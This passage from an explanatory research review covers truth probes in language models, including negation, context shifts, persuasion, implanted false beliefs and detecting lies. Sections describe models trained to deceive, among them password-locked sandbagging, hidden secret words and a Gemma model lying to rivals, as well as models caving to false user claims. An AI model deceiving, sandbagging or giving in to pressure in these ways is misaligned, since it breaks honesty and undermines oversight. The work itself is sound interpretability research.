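| Contradiction | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.74 | −0.21 |
| No clear view | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The probe that does not clearly favor either answer has the lowest contradiction index, because its "Yes" and "No" scores do not have to add up to 1. Polar consistency detects this case, but it is 0 for a probe that always returns 0.5, so neither measure is safe to use without also checking accuracy.

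Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the larger models, replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt" shifted the contradiction index by 0.322 on average, while constructing the pairs differently shifted it by only 0.073. The probes were therefore responding to "not" rather than just to an extra word. But in layers where the probes separated safe from harmful statements at least 75% of the time, the median index was 0.41, compared with 0.5 for a probe that always returns 0.5. Because the labels concern harm, even a consistent probe might be detecting approval rather than belief.

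### One direction for truth and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They describe an activation as

activation ≈ topic average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both polarities. The vector t_P is sensitive to polarity: among affirmative statements it points towards the true ones, but among negated statements it points towards the false ones.

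In an invented example, let t_G be (2, 0) and t_P be (0, 3), with the topic average already subtracted:

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score from a probe trained on affirmative statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surat is in India. | +1 | +1 | (2, 3) | 13 |
| Surat is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | (−2, −3) | −13 |
| Surat is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | (2, −3) | −5 |
| Surat is not in India. | −1 | −1 | (−2, 3) | 5 |

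The first number is positive when the sentence is true, and the second is positive when the city is in the named country, whether or not the sentence contains "not". A difference-of-means probe trained on the affirmative statements uses the direction (2, 3), which combines both numbers, and it misclassifies both negated statements.

The outcome depends on which vector is longer. A true negated statement scores

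(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

which is 4 − 9, or −5, in the example. If t_P were (0, 1), the score would be 4 − 1, or 3, and the same training would produce a probe that handles negation correctly.

Separating the two directions requires both affirmative and negated statements. The method in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* subtracts the average for false statements from the average for true ones, separately for affirmative and negated statements. In the example, this gives (4, 6) and (4, −6), respectively. Their sum, (8, 0), lies along t_G, and their difference, (0, 12), lies along t_P.

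Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B and tested them on topics left out of training. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements well. The polarity-sensitive direction classified affirmative statements well but had near-zero accuracy on negated ones. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B, so they call it universal. *Social Priors* (2026) applied their method to the larger Qwen3-32B, where the general direction had an AUROC of 1.0 within each polarity.

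Their classifier, which combines the general direction with a correction for polarity, correctly classified 93.9% of statements about new topics. Ordinary logistic regression trained on the same balanced data reached 94.5%. So training on enough negated statements fixes the problem without a special method, at least for simple facts.

### Is the fault in the probe or the model?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues argue that the inconsistency is in the models, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann had blamed the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in each of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. In the more capable models, the kind of probe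 made almost no difference. The variation between models fits the formula above, since t_G may be longer relative to t_P in one model than in another.

Bao and colleagues also tested probes on claims joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements did better than chance on both kinds, though less well on "or" in three topics. Bürger and colleagues found no major third direction when they added such claims. Their classifier labelled 75.1% of them correctly without having been trained on any.

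These results are weaker than they look. In the "and" statements that both teams used, each of the two claims is true about 71% of the time, so that half of the statements are true. A probe that detected only whether the second claim was true would label every true statement correctly and mislabel about 41% of the false ones as true. Its accuracy and AUROC would both be about 0.79, so scores in that range don't show that the activations represent the combined claim.

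### How the reading changes with depth

Both teams probed a single layer of each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi probed every layer, using tasks of increasing difficulty. Half of the items in each task are false; these examples are all true:

| Task | What judging it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | one fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
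| F1 | one fact and "not" | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | a count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | a count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Munich, Paris, Dortmund, Beijing. |
| F5 | two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Munich, Paris, Berlin, Boston, Beijing. |
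| A1 | one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

The experiments used four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on F0 was nearly perfect on new F0 statements. But in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on F1 was close to 0, meaning it nearly always ranked false negations above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way ranked negations correctly.

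The lengths of the two directions explain the reversal. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction (t_P) accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variation in the activations and the general direction (t_G) for about 0.1. At layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more, and the polarity-sensitive direction was fading. Since these shares grow with squared length, |t_G|² − |t_P|² is negative at layer 7, about zero at layer 12 and positive by layer 16.

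The early probes capture whether the city and country belong together, which Poulis and colleagues describe less precisely as polarity. Every F1 statement contains "not", so a probe that detected only that word would have an AUROC of 0.5, not 0.

The model seems to need several layers to combine that match with the polarity when it judges a negated statement. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B build a representation of the negated concept in their middle layers. Some attention heads in late layers then promote answers that ignore "not", and switching off late attention made the answers much more accurate. A probe on the middle layers could therefore classify a negated statement correctly even when the model answers incorrectly.

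In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) found causal evidence for the combining step. They gave models an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether a claim such as "John visited PlaceA" must be true, must be false or is undetermined. In Qwen3-8B, they located one part of the activation that encodes whether the two sentences describe the same event and another that encodes whether their polarities agree. When the events matched, copying the polarity part from another run changed the answer as predicted more than 99% of the time. Copying worked almost as well for "failed to", which contains no negation word, even though they had located the polarity part using only "did not". However, this part may just encode the answer the model is about to give, and the task tests what follows from a supplied sentence, not facts the model has stored.

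The depth at which the reading recovers also depends on training. *Represented but misread* (2026) probed two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, two thirds of the way through their layers. It measured d′, the gap between the average scores of true and false statements divided by their spread. At that depth, probes trained on simple statements still scored false negated statements higher on average than true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. Fine-tuning the models on example responses raised d′ to +0.69 and +3.05. Poulis and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models, so the recovery they saw may have come at an earlier layer than it would in base models.

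Poulis and colleagues conclude that Bürger and colleagues' two-dimensional structure is a stage in processing rather than a universal property. Layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues probed, is about where the two directions cross over. The same stage may well occur in many models, so the results count against universality across layers more than universality across models. The results also support the general direction, which in later layers accounts for truth in simple facts and their negations almost by itself. But choosing the layer where true and false statements are furthest apart, as both earlier teams did, can select one where the model has not finished applying "not". This may be why Bao and colleagues' probes failed on two topics in Llama-3.1-8B, which they also probed at layer 12.

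### Harder claims

The general direction works less well when the model has to count. At layer 25, probes trained on F0 transferred well to F1, F2 and F3, but much less well to F4 and F5. F3 is easier than it looks because the model can check the two cities separately, without counting. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list to three cities, even a probe trained on that task dropped from an AUROC of about 1.0 to about 0.8. Longer lists made little further difference.

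On F4, a probe trained on F4 reached 0.82, while one trained on F3 reached 0.57. The activations therefore contain information about whether the count is right, but along a different direction from the one the F3 probe learned. Performance also declined in arithmetic, where a probe trained on A1 did well on A1, worse on A2 and worse again on A3. A probe trained on A2 still scored below 0.65 on A3.

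A low score on A3 may reflect a limitation of the model rather than the probe. If the model can't compute (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) while processing the equation, it holds no belief about whether the answer is 13, and a reading near 0.5 would be correct. Comparing the probes' readings with the models' answers would help separate these two explanations, but Poulis and colleagues did not do this.

### Asking the model to judge

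The probes above read plain statements. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then trained new probes at the end of the prompt. For F0 to F2, the new probes' directions were almost perpendicular to those of the old probes in some layers. Probes trained on plain statements did much worse on the new prompts, in certain layers for F0 and F1 and consistently for F3 to F5. Different wordings of the added instruction gave similar probe directions.

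The instruction also made truth directions more similar across some tasks. A2 probes transferred weakly to F0, F1 and F2 without the instruction, but their average AUROC on those tasks was 0.96 with it. Transfer to the counting tasks remained poor even with the instruction.

Extra words alone don't explain this, because putting "Green table running bright" before the statement changed the directions less and didn't improve transfer. The question alone doesn't explain it either, because when Poulis and colleagues kept "Is the following correct?" but dropped "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those for plain statements. A probe placed after "Answer:" may therefore be detecting the reply the model is about to give, which could differ from how the model represented the claim as it processed it.

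## Which changes of context should move a belief

An instruction to judge correctness can change a probe's readings even though it contains no information about the claim. Other surrounding text does bear on the claim, and a believer should take it into account. Three kinds of text could come before "The city of Surat is located in India":

| Kind | Example | Effect on the credence |
|---|---|---|
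| Evidence | A railway timetable lists Surat between Mumbai and Ahmedabad. | should rise |
| Irrelevant text | The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates. | should stay the same |
| Pressure without a reason | Are you sure? I'll be upset if you say India again. | should stay about the same |

Bayes' rule gives the right size for the change:

odds after = odds before × P(text | claim is true) / P(text | claim is false)

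Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, that Surat is in India. It then reads a gazetteer entry that places Surat in Pakistan, and such an entry is 20 times as likely if Surat is not in India. The odds should fall to 9 to 20 and the credence to about 0.31. Staying at 0.9 would be wrong, even though Surat is in India. A model whose credences never changed would resist irrelevant text and pressure, but it could never learn that it was mistaken.

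For irrelevant text the likelihood ratio is 1, so the credence should stay the same. An objection from a user can carry a little information. If users object to 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, an objection halves the odds that the answer is right, and a credence of 0.9 falls to 0.82. If the same user repeats the objection, the credence should hardly move again, since someone who has objected once will probably persist whether or not the answer is right.

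### Premises that should and should not matter

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether probes respond to evidence in this way. They used four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. One of their two datasets contains school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. The prompt first calls some premises correct, for example that December falls in New York's winter, and then calls one of the two answers correct or incorrect. Other versions of the prompt call the premises incorrect, replace them with unrelated premises or random characters, or leave them out.

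These are the average readings of the most accurate logistic probes on Llama-2-7B:

| Answer and premises | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Supported answer, premises called correct | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Supported answer, premises called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| All answers, no premises | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Contradicted answer, premises called incorrect | 0.41 | 0.40 |
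| Contradicted answer, premises called correct | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The supported answers are also correct, so part of the gap between 0.78 and 0.24 may come from what the model already knew. The fall from 0.78 to 0.59 is better evidence that the premises matter, because the answers are the same and the only difference is whether the prompt presents the premises as true. Even a probe trained without premises detected this change.

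The probes also responded to text that should have had no effect. For the probe trained without premises, an unrelated premise moved the reading on average 0.90 times as far as the real one did, and random characters moved it 1.04 times as far. Training with premises reduced these figures to 0.58 and 0.52. The words around the premise, which call something "correct", were the same in each case, so they may have caused some of the movement.

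When a prompt labels a true premise incorrect, the premise should stop supporting the answer if the model accepts the label, and the label should make no difference if the model relies on its own judgment of the premise. The reading of 0.59 lies between these two outcomes. In OLMo-7B, instruction tuning made the later layers more sensitive to the label. Neither response is always right, since some texts deserve more trust than others.

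Schouten and colleagues then changed the activations of Llama-2-13B instead of its text, moving those of affirmed premises towards "false" along a truth direction in layers 8 to 14. The readings of answers the premises supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and those of answers they contradicted rose. So a premise's position along the direction partly determines the position of a conclusion that depends on it. Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief to be used in this way.

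The intervention may instead have just disrupted how the model processed the premises, which would also lower high probe readings and raise low ones. But the researchers moved the activations by the same distance along every direction they tested, and the logistic probe's direction had less effect than the others, so the choice of direction matters too. The experiment measured only the probe's reading of the answer, so it doesn't show that the model would have written something different.

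### Stability as a mark of belief

Some philosophers make resistance to new information part of what a belief is. On Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory, a rational person's beliefs rest on a claim whose probability stays high whatever compatible information they learn. With a threshold of one half, a claim A is stable if

P(A | B) > 1/2 for every B that is compatible with A and has a probability above 0.

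A claim can have a high credence without being stable. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, the credence that ticket 7 will lose is 0.99, but it drops to 0.5 if we learn that the winner is either 7 or 8. If the lottery is rigged so that ticket 8 has a 60% chance, "ticket 8 will win" is stable at a credence of only 0.6, because ruling out other tickets can only raise it. A stable belief isn't rigid, since information incompatible with the claim may still overturn it.

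Dies and colleagues drew on this idea in P-StaT ("perturbation stability of truth"). They begin with the true statements that a model accepts, then treat some statements that are neither true nor false as though they were true, and check which judgments change. A retraction is a true statement that the model accepted before the change but not after, and an expansion is one that it accepts only after. If a model accepts 80 of 100 true statements, then stops accepting 30 of those and starts accepting 5 others, its retraction rate is 30/80, or 37.5%, and its expansion rate is 5/20, or 25%.

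The added statements are either familiar fictional ones or synthetic ones with names like Norminsk. A program assembled these names from common letter sequences, and the researchers checked them against databases and the web. One synthetic set follows the letter patterns of real names, and another follows those of fictional names. If familiarity matters, the synthetic statements should shift a model's beliefs more than the fictional ones.

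In the behavioural half of the study, the added statements came before the question in the prompt. Across 21 models, the median retraction rates for cities were 51% and 53% with the two synthetic sets and 27% with fictional statements. For word definitions, they were 49% and 67% with the synthetic sets and 34% with fictional statements. The ordering was much the same when the researchers used shorter lists, or when the baseline was a prompt full of true statements instead of an empty one, so extra text alone doesn't explain the difference.

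These answers fail Leitgeb's test only if the test is read loosely. A statement about Norminsk is compatible with Surat being in India, so a stable credence that Surat is in India should stay above one half. But the researchers recorded only which of three options was most probable, and they counted a move from "true" to "neither" as a retraction. A hundred assertions about unknown places may also suggest that the prompt is about an invented world, where "neither" is a more sensible answer. Some of the retracted statements, such as "A violin is a string," were doubtful to begin with.

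### When only the probe has changed

In the other half of P-StaT, the researchers left the model unchanged and retrained the sAwMIL probe with some of the added statements labelled true. The original and retrained probes read the same activations, so a retraction here comes from a shift in the probe's boundary, not a change in the model.

An invented example with a difference-of-means probe shows how this happens. Suppose the activations of true statements average (4, 2), those of false statements (0, 4) and those of synthetic statements (2, 0), with equal numbers of each. One held-out true statement has the activation (3, 5).

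| Synthetic statements count as | Average labelled true | Average of the rest | Score of the held-out statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| not true | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | 1.5 |
| true | (3, 1) | (0, 4) | −3 |

The new labels tilt the boundary, and the statement ends up on the other side of it without having moved.

In the real experiment, retractions were rare. The median rate was below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word definitions, and few individual models exceeded 10%, so a loss as large as 32.7% is exceptional. The researchers also included a control in which the added "statements" were random numbers with the same average and spread as real activations. These are the retractions as a share of all true test statements, pooled over the 21 models:

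| Added as true | Cities | Medicines | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, based on real names | 0.7% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Synthetic, based on fictional names | 0.9% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| Fictional | 2.1% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Random numbers | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.9% |

For medicines and word definitions, random numbers caused about as many retractions as the synthetic statements did, even though the numbers have no meaning. For cities, they caused more. The fictional statements also caused more retractions than the synthetic ones for cities, which is the reverse of what the familiarity explanation predicts. The prompting results support that explanation much better than the probing results do.

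Dies and colleagues partly accept this kind of argument. When they repeated the experiment with a difference-of-means probe, the random numbers caused retraction rates of about 30% to nearly 100%. They attributed this to the probe's sensitivity rather than to instability in the models. Probe sensitivity could also explain the smaller changes with sAwMIL. Its low retraction rates do show that most true statements lie far enough from the boundary to stay on the same side when the labels change.

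### One probe across a whole conversation

To test whether context changes the model's own state, researchers can keep the probe fixed and vary the text before the claim. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They asked the model yes-or-no questions, supplied each answer in turn, and recorded an activation as the model processed "Yes" or "No". For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one. This margin is positive when the probe scores the true answer as more factual.

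A first probe failed when the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included two deliberately wrong answers. Its margins became negative, possibly because it was detecting which answer the model was expected to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the new probe had to favour the true answer in both ordinary and opposite-day conversations.

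They then replayed a conversation in which the AI speaker talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Margins reversed for questions about the conversation's own topic but stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The same happened with a conversation about whether the model is conscious, although the "true" answers there are open to dispute. The effect was much the same whether Gemma had taken part in the conversation or another model had written it.

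Nothing in these conversations is good evidence about chakras, so a belief about them should not have reversed. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the probe follows the role the model is playing. The margins swung back and forth as the speaker changed in a scripted argument between two copies of a model, but barely moved after a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun. This fits Ghosh's finding that truth probes follow a persona.

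The reversal could also mean that the model now represents truth on these topics along a different direction, as can happen when wording changes. The old direction still worked on general questions about other subjects, but retraining a probe on the conversation's topic would test this more directly. The study covers only a few conversations, and it records activations after the answer has appeared, so it can't establish that those activations influence what the model says. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, so tests on small models may miss it.

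### Answers as evidence accumulates

Most studies of changing beliefs record only what models say. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, separated the three kinds of context by using puzzles in which logic determines the right response at every turn. In one, the model has a list of possible rules for sequences of three numbers, such as "ascending order", and learns whether particular sequences obey the hidden rule. It must keep an up-to-date list of the rules that remain possible. The researchers added redundant evidence, a correction to earlier evidence, or irrelevant remarks, including flattery, appeals to authority and emotional pressure. The other puzzle concerns faults in a circuit. Qwen3.5-9B often failed:

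| Failure | Rules | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after redundant evidence | 47.0% | 43.2% |
| Wrong after a correction | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Right without irrelevant remarks, wrong with them | 83.7% | 95.4% |

A puzzle counts as a failure if the model fails it in any of several runs, so these rates are higher than the chance of failing in a single run. Appeals to authority caused the most failures. Rewarding the model for correct lists on the rule puzzles lowered the rates in the first column to 6.0%, 8.0% and 18.6%, even though training included no irrelevant remarks. The model also became better at accepting corrections, so it had not just become less likely to change its answers.

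A wrong list may reflect poor reasoning rather than an unstable belief. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct and testing whether the model's choices stay consistent as the context grows. Consistency did not improve with model size alone, but did improve with further training on code and mathematics. The same training also increased logical failures, so a model can become more consistent with its earlier choices while reasoning worse. Consistent choices could also come from many different internal states, including a habit of repeating whatever the context already contains.

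### Answers under persuasion

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) used false messages written by GPT-4o to argue with six models for up to four turns. After each turn, they asked the original question separately, required a bare yes or no, and left this check out of the conversation. The check therefore catches models that reject the argument in their reply but change their answer. The robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of all questions that a model answered correctly at first and incorrectly by the fourth turn. On general knowledge, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.0 and the small Llama 3.2-3B scored 4.3. Larger models were not always more robust. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 49.3 across three subjects, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 32.5.

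The score also credits a model for questions it got wrong from the start. Some of the messages contained invented statistics, which a model can't check and might reasonably treat as evidence. Messages with statistics lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on medical questions from 42.9 to 28.2. But just making the messages more polite lowered it to 32.4, so much of the loss can occur without new evidence.

On moral and political questions, even a large shift may be a response to reasons. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* that GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions after ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions after reading texts. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which choosing an action implied a position. When another model used information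 to persuade GPT-5, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated positions but only 43.3% of its actions. On a dispositional account of belief, actions are also evidence of what a model believes, and here they suggest a smaller change. Geng and colleagues note that neither measure necessarily matches an internal belief.

Repeating a question tests a belief less severely than challenging the answer. *Jagged Judges* (2026) had nine recent models judge whether texts were toxic, unsafe or written by AI, among other tasks. Asking again, or making trivial changes to the prompt, changed only 2% to 9% of their verdicts. Falsely telling the models that other reviewers disagreed changed 19% to 71%, depending on the task, and having a second model argue with them over ten turns, adapting its arguments as it went, changed 62% to 91%. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdicts least under repetition, but it changed 44%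 of them under sustained pressure. Where the right verdict was known, most changes were for the worse. The researchers had chosen items on which the models were likely to be uncertain, so the rates would probably be lower for a claim like Surat's location.

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking only "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while an explicit false claim changed 15% to 34%. When an answer changes, the model may have lowered its credence or may only have gone along with the user.

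Activations could help separate these possibilities, but most evidence so far concerns the answer a model is about to give. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used activations from a model's written reasoning to predict how strongly it would prefer the correct answer to the user's wrong one. The predictions explained 74% of the variation in this preference in an 8-billion-parameter model. However, a model could lean towards the user's answer without believing it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that probes could detect perfectly whether a user had objected, but found no single direction that usefully predicted whether the model would give in. Larger models or other parts of the network may contain such a direction.

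## Tests on models whose beliefs are known

A capable model's beliefs about simple facts nearly always match the truth, so a high score on those facts doesn't show whether a probe detects the model's beliefs or the truth.

A game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how misleading such a coincidence can be. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and reverse for a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are the same, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could be detecting either. With a rival they are opposites, so for any probe

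AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the required answer = 1

In a Gemma model that deceived every rival, a probe trained on ally conversations scored 0.006 for the truth on rival conversations, and so 0.994 for the answer the model was required to give. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the truth, though it also had about twice as many training examples. Testing on more ally conversations would not have exposed the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes that were both perfect on ally conversations scored 0.080 and 0.986 for the truth on the same rival conversations.

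To separate belief from truth, researchers need claims on which the two differ. A model's wrong answers to ordinary questions are a poor source of these claims because the model may only be guessing. Researchers have instead tried to give models specific false beliefs, or to build models that say the opposite of what they believe.

### Implanting a false claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The claims varied in plausibility:

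| Category | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | In December 2024, Assad's regime in Syria crushed an uprising. |
| Event before the training data ends | 5 | In 2022, the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV Golf league. |
| Subtle falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |

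For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, because the claim alone leaves too many details unspecified. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, a reader would want to know whether the year still had the same length.

They compared three methods. The first, prompting, leaves the model's weights unchanged. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one. For the second, editing, they used AlphaEdit, which looks for the layer that stores a fact and alters the weights there, so that "the optimal temperature for baking cakes" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. AlphaEdit handles only simple associations, so they had to break each description into single sentences.

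The remaining method is synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the researchers trained the target model to predict them along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The target model usually began giving answers that fit the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

### How deep the beliefs went

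Slocum and colleagues call a belief deep if the model uses it in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents known truths. This standard resembles Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria but adds resistance to challenge.

A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven. It should also allow for extra wear on ovens when it estimates what bakeries spend on maintenance. Prompted models and models trained on documents mostly passed tests like these, except on egregious claims, while edited models mostly failed. Asking in another language is a harder test than paraphrasing in English. The trained models gave matching answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, even though their documents were all in English, and prompted models also passed.

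When challenged, prompted models often gave the claim up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it. In one challenge, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns, and the models trained on documents sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, which had learned six of the claims from documents, changed sides mid-reasoning at most 10% of the time.

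Slocum and colleagues also checked whether the trained models were only pretending to believe the claims. They told an unmodified model to pretend that a claim was true, and it did so convincingly on ordinary questions. When a false answer would have caused real harm, the unmodified model stopped pretending much more often than the trained model abandoned its claim, at least for subtle falsehoods and events before the end of the training data.

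One kind of evidence did move the trained models a long way. They often accepted the truth when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of it. An unmodified model moved about as far toward the falsehood when the search returned a detailed account of that, so the shift is better evidence of how models treat search results than of how weakly the trained models held the implanted claims. A model that believed a claim should also give some weight to a detailed source that contradicts it.

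The models' belief in the egregiously false claims stayed shallow. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. A claim's prior plausibility predicted such failures fairly well. This plausibility, measured as the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer in a two-option question, accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in most measures of belief.

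### What the probes detected

Slocum and colleagues trained a standard logistic probe on 200 true and false statements that assigned things to categories, such as the statement that a Colombian airline is a company. They applied the probe to true and false answers to questions about each implanted claim. They counted a belief as implanted when the probe labelled the false answer true and the true answer false.

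A probe trained on truth labels followed the implanted claim instead of the truth for most claims, whether the researchers had implanted them with prompts or documents, though less often for egregious ones. This is good evidence that such probes respond to something about the model's own state and don't simply recover the facts.

But that state may not be belief. The probe gave similar readings for prompted models, which often abandoned the claims when challenged, so it may detect what a model accepts in the current context. When the system prompt told the models to scrutinize what they had learned, the readings fell further for prompted models than for trained ones. The probe may also detect how likely a sentence is as text. Training on twenty million tokens of documents that assert a claim raises the probability a model assigns to sentences stating it, and Sturgeon and colleagues caution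 that truth probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief.

A stricter test is to search the activations for any direction that still separates the implanted falsehoods from truths. Slocum and colleagues call this adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. The implanted true claims were meant to keep the probe from succeeding just by recognizing which claims came from synthetic documents.

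The adversarial probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The later events are an easy case because the model had no contrary knowledge to overwrite. The unmodified model also tended to favour the false versions already, since the real events were surprising.

The results of the standard and adversarial probes are compatible, because an implanted claim can resemble truths more than falsehoods and still differ detectably from truths. Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief. A person may remember learning one fact at school and another from a newspaper without doubting either. When they broke down the adversarial direction with a sparse autoencoder, Slocum and colleagues found features for false statements and conspiracy theories, but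 also for hypothetical scenarios and for whether something is normal or unusual. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text did. The probe may partly have learned that style, especially if the documents about false claims expressed more surprise than those about true ones.

The measures agree about some implanted claims and conflict about others:

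| Method and claims | Used in related tasks | Kept under challenge | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, events before the end of training data | mostly | mostly | reads as true | misses three of five |
| Documents, subtle falsehoods | mostly | mostly | reads as true | detects most |
| Documents, egregious falsehoods | less often | often not | less often true | detects most |
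| Prompts, all but egregious falsehoods | mostly | often not | reads as true | detects most |

### Looking for signs of disbelief

Training on documents requires a new run for every claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to treat any statement inside a special tag in its prompt as its own knowledge. They trained it on documents about thousands of invented facts, putting the relevant fact in the tag before each document. They measured how often the model acted on a new tagged claim without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, the rate for Qwen3-8B was 0.09 before this training and 0.86 after training on ten thousand facts.

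Because a model could learn this behaviour without believing anything, the researchers also looked for internal signs of disbelief. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation in the middle layers pushes the model towards, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the tag contained a false claim than when it contained no claim. In the trained model, they appeared about as weakly for false claims as for true ones.

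The original model's result is hard to reconcile with that of Slocum and colleagues, whose standard probe classified false claims in a prompt as true without any change to the model's weights. The difference may come from the models or the prompts, since Slocum and colleagues used a larger model and a persuasive text chosen from 20. Another possible explanation is that a model can represent a claim as true in the current context while still representing it as false in general.

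When a user pushed back, the model with the tag gave up its claims more often than models trained on documents about a single claim, so the lens result also didn't guarantee a robust belief. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on tagged claims without citing them, even in its written reasoning. This raised the measured belief rate further but made it less trustworthy, because a model can earn the reward by learning not to mention the tag.

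### Models that may not have been lying

Researchers can also separate belief from output by studying a model that conceals a belief. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green, for example, is lying only if it still believes that it is not. The model may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex, with no internal sign that the sentence is false.

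Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs ascribed to them. Some developers had checked only the models' behaviour. For example, one kind of model performs badly on tests unless the prompt contains a password, but it could do this without representing that it can do better. Other developers had kept a secret word out of the training text and shown that the model's hints still pointed to it. This is better evidence, but the model may have learned which hints to give without representing the word.

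Many of these models started from Llama 3.3 70B, which adds to the doubt because that model is unreliable about itself. Even without special training, it said that it had a hidden objective. *Did you lie?* reports that it confessed falsely 17% to 27% of the time on three sets of questions about hidden goals and similar behaviour. On one of these sets, two Qwen models confessed falsely at most 2.5% of the time. If researchers use such unreliable self-reports to label a model's statements as lies, some labels will be wrong, and even a perfect detector will appear to make mistakes.

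### Thirteen models with verified beliefs

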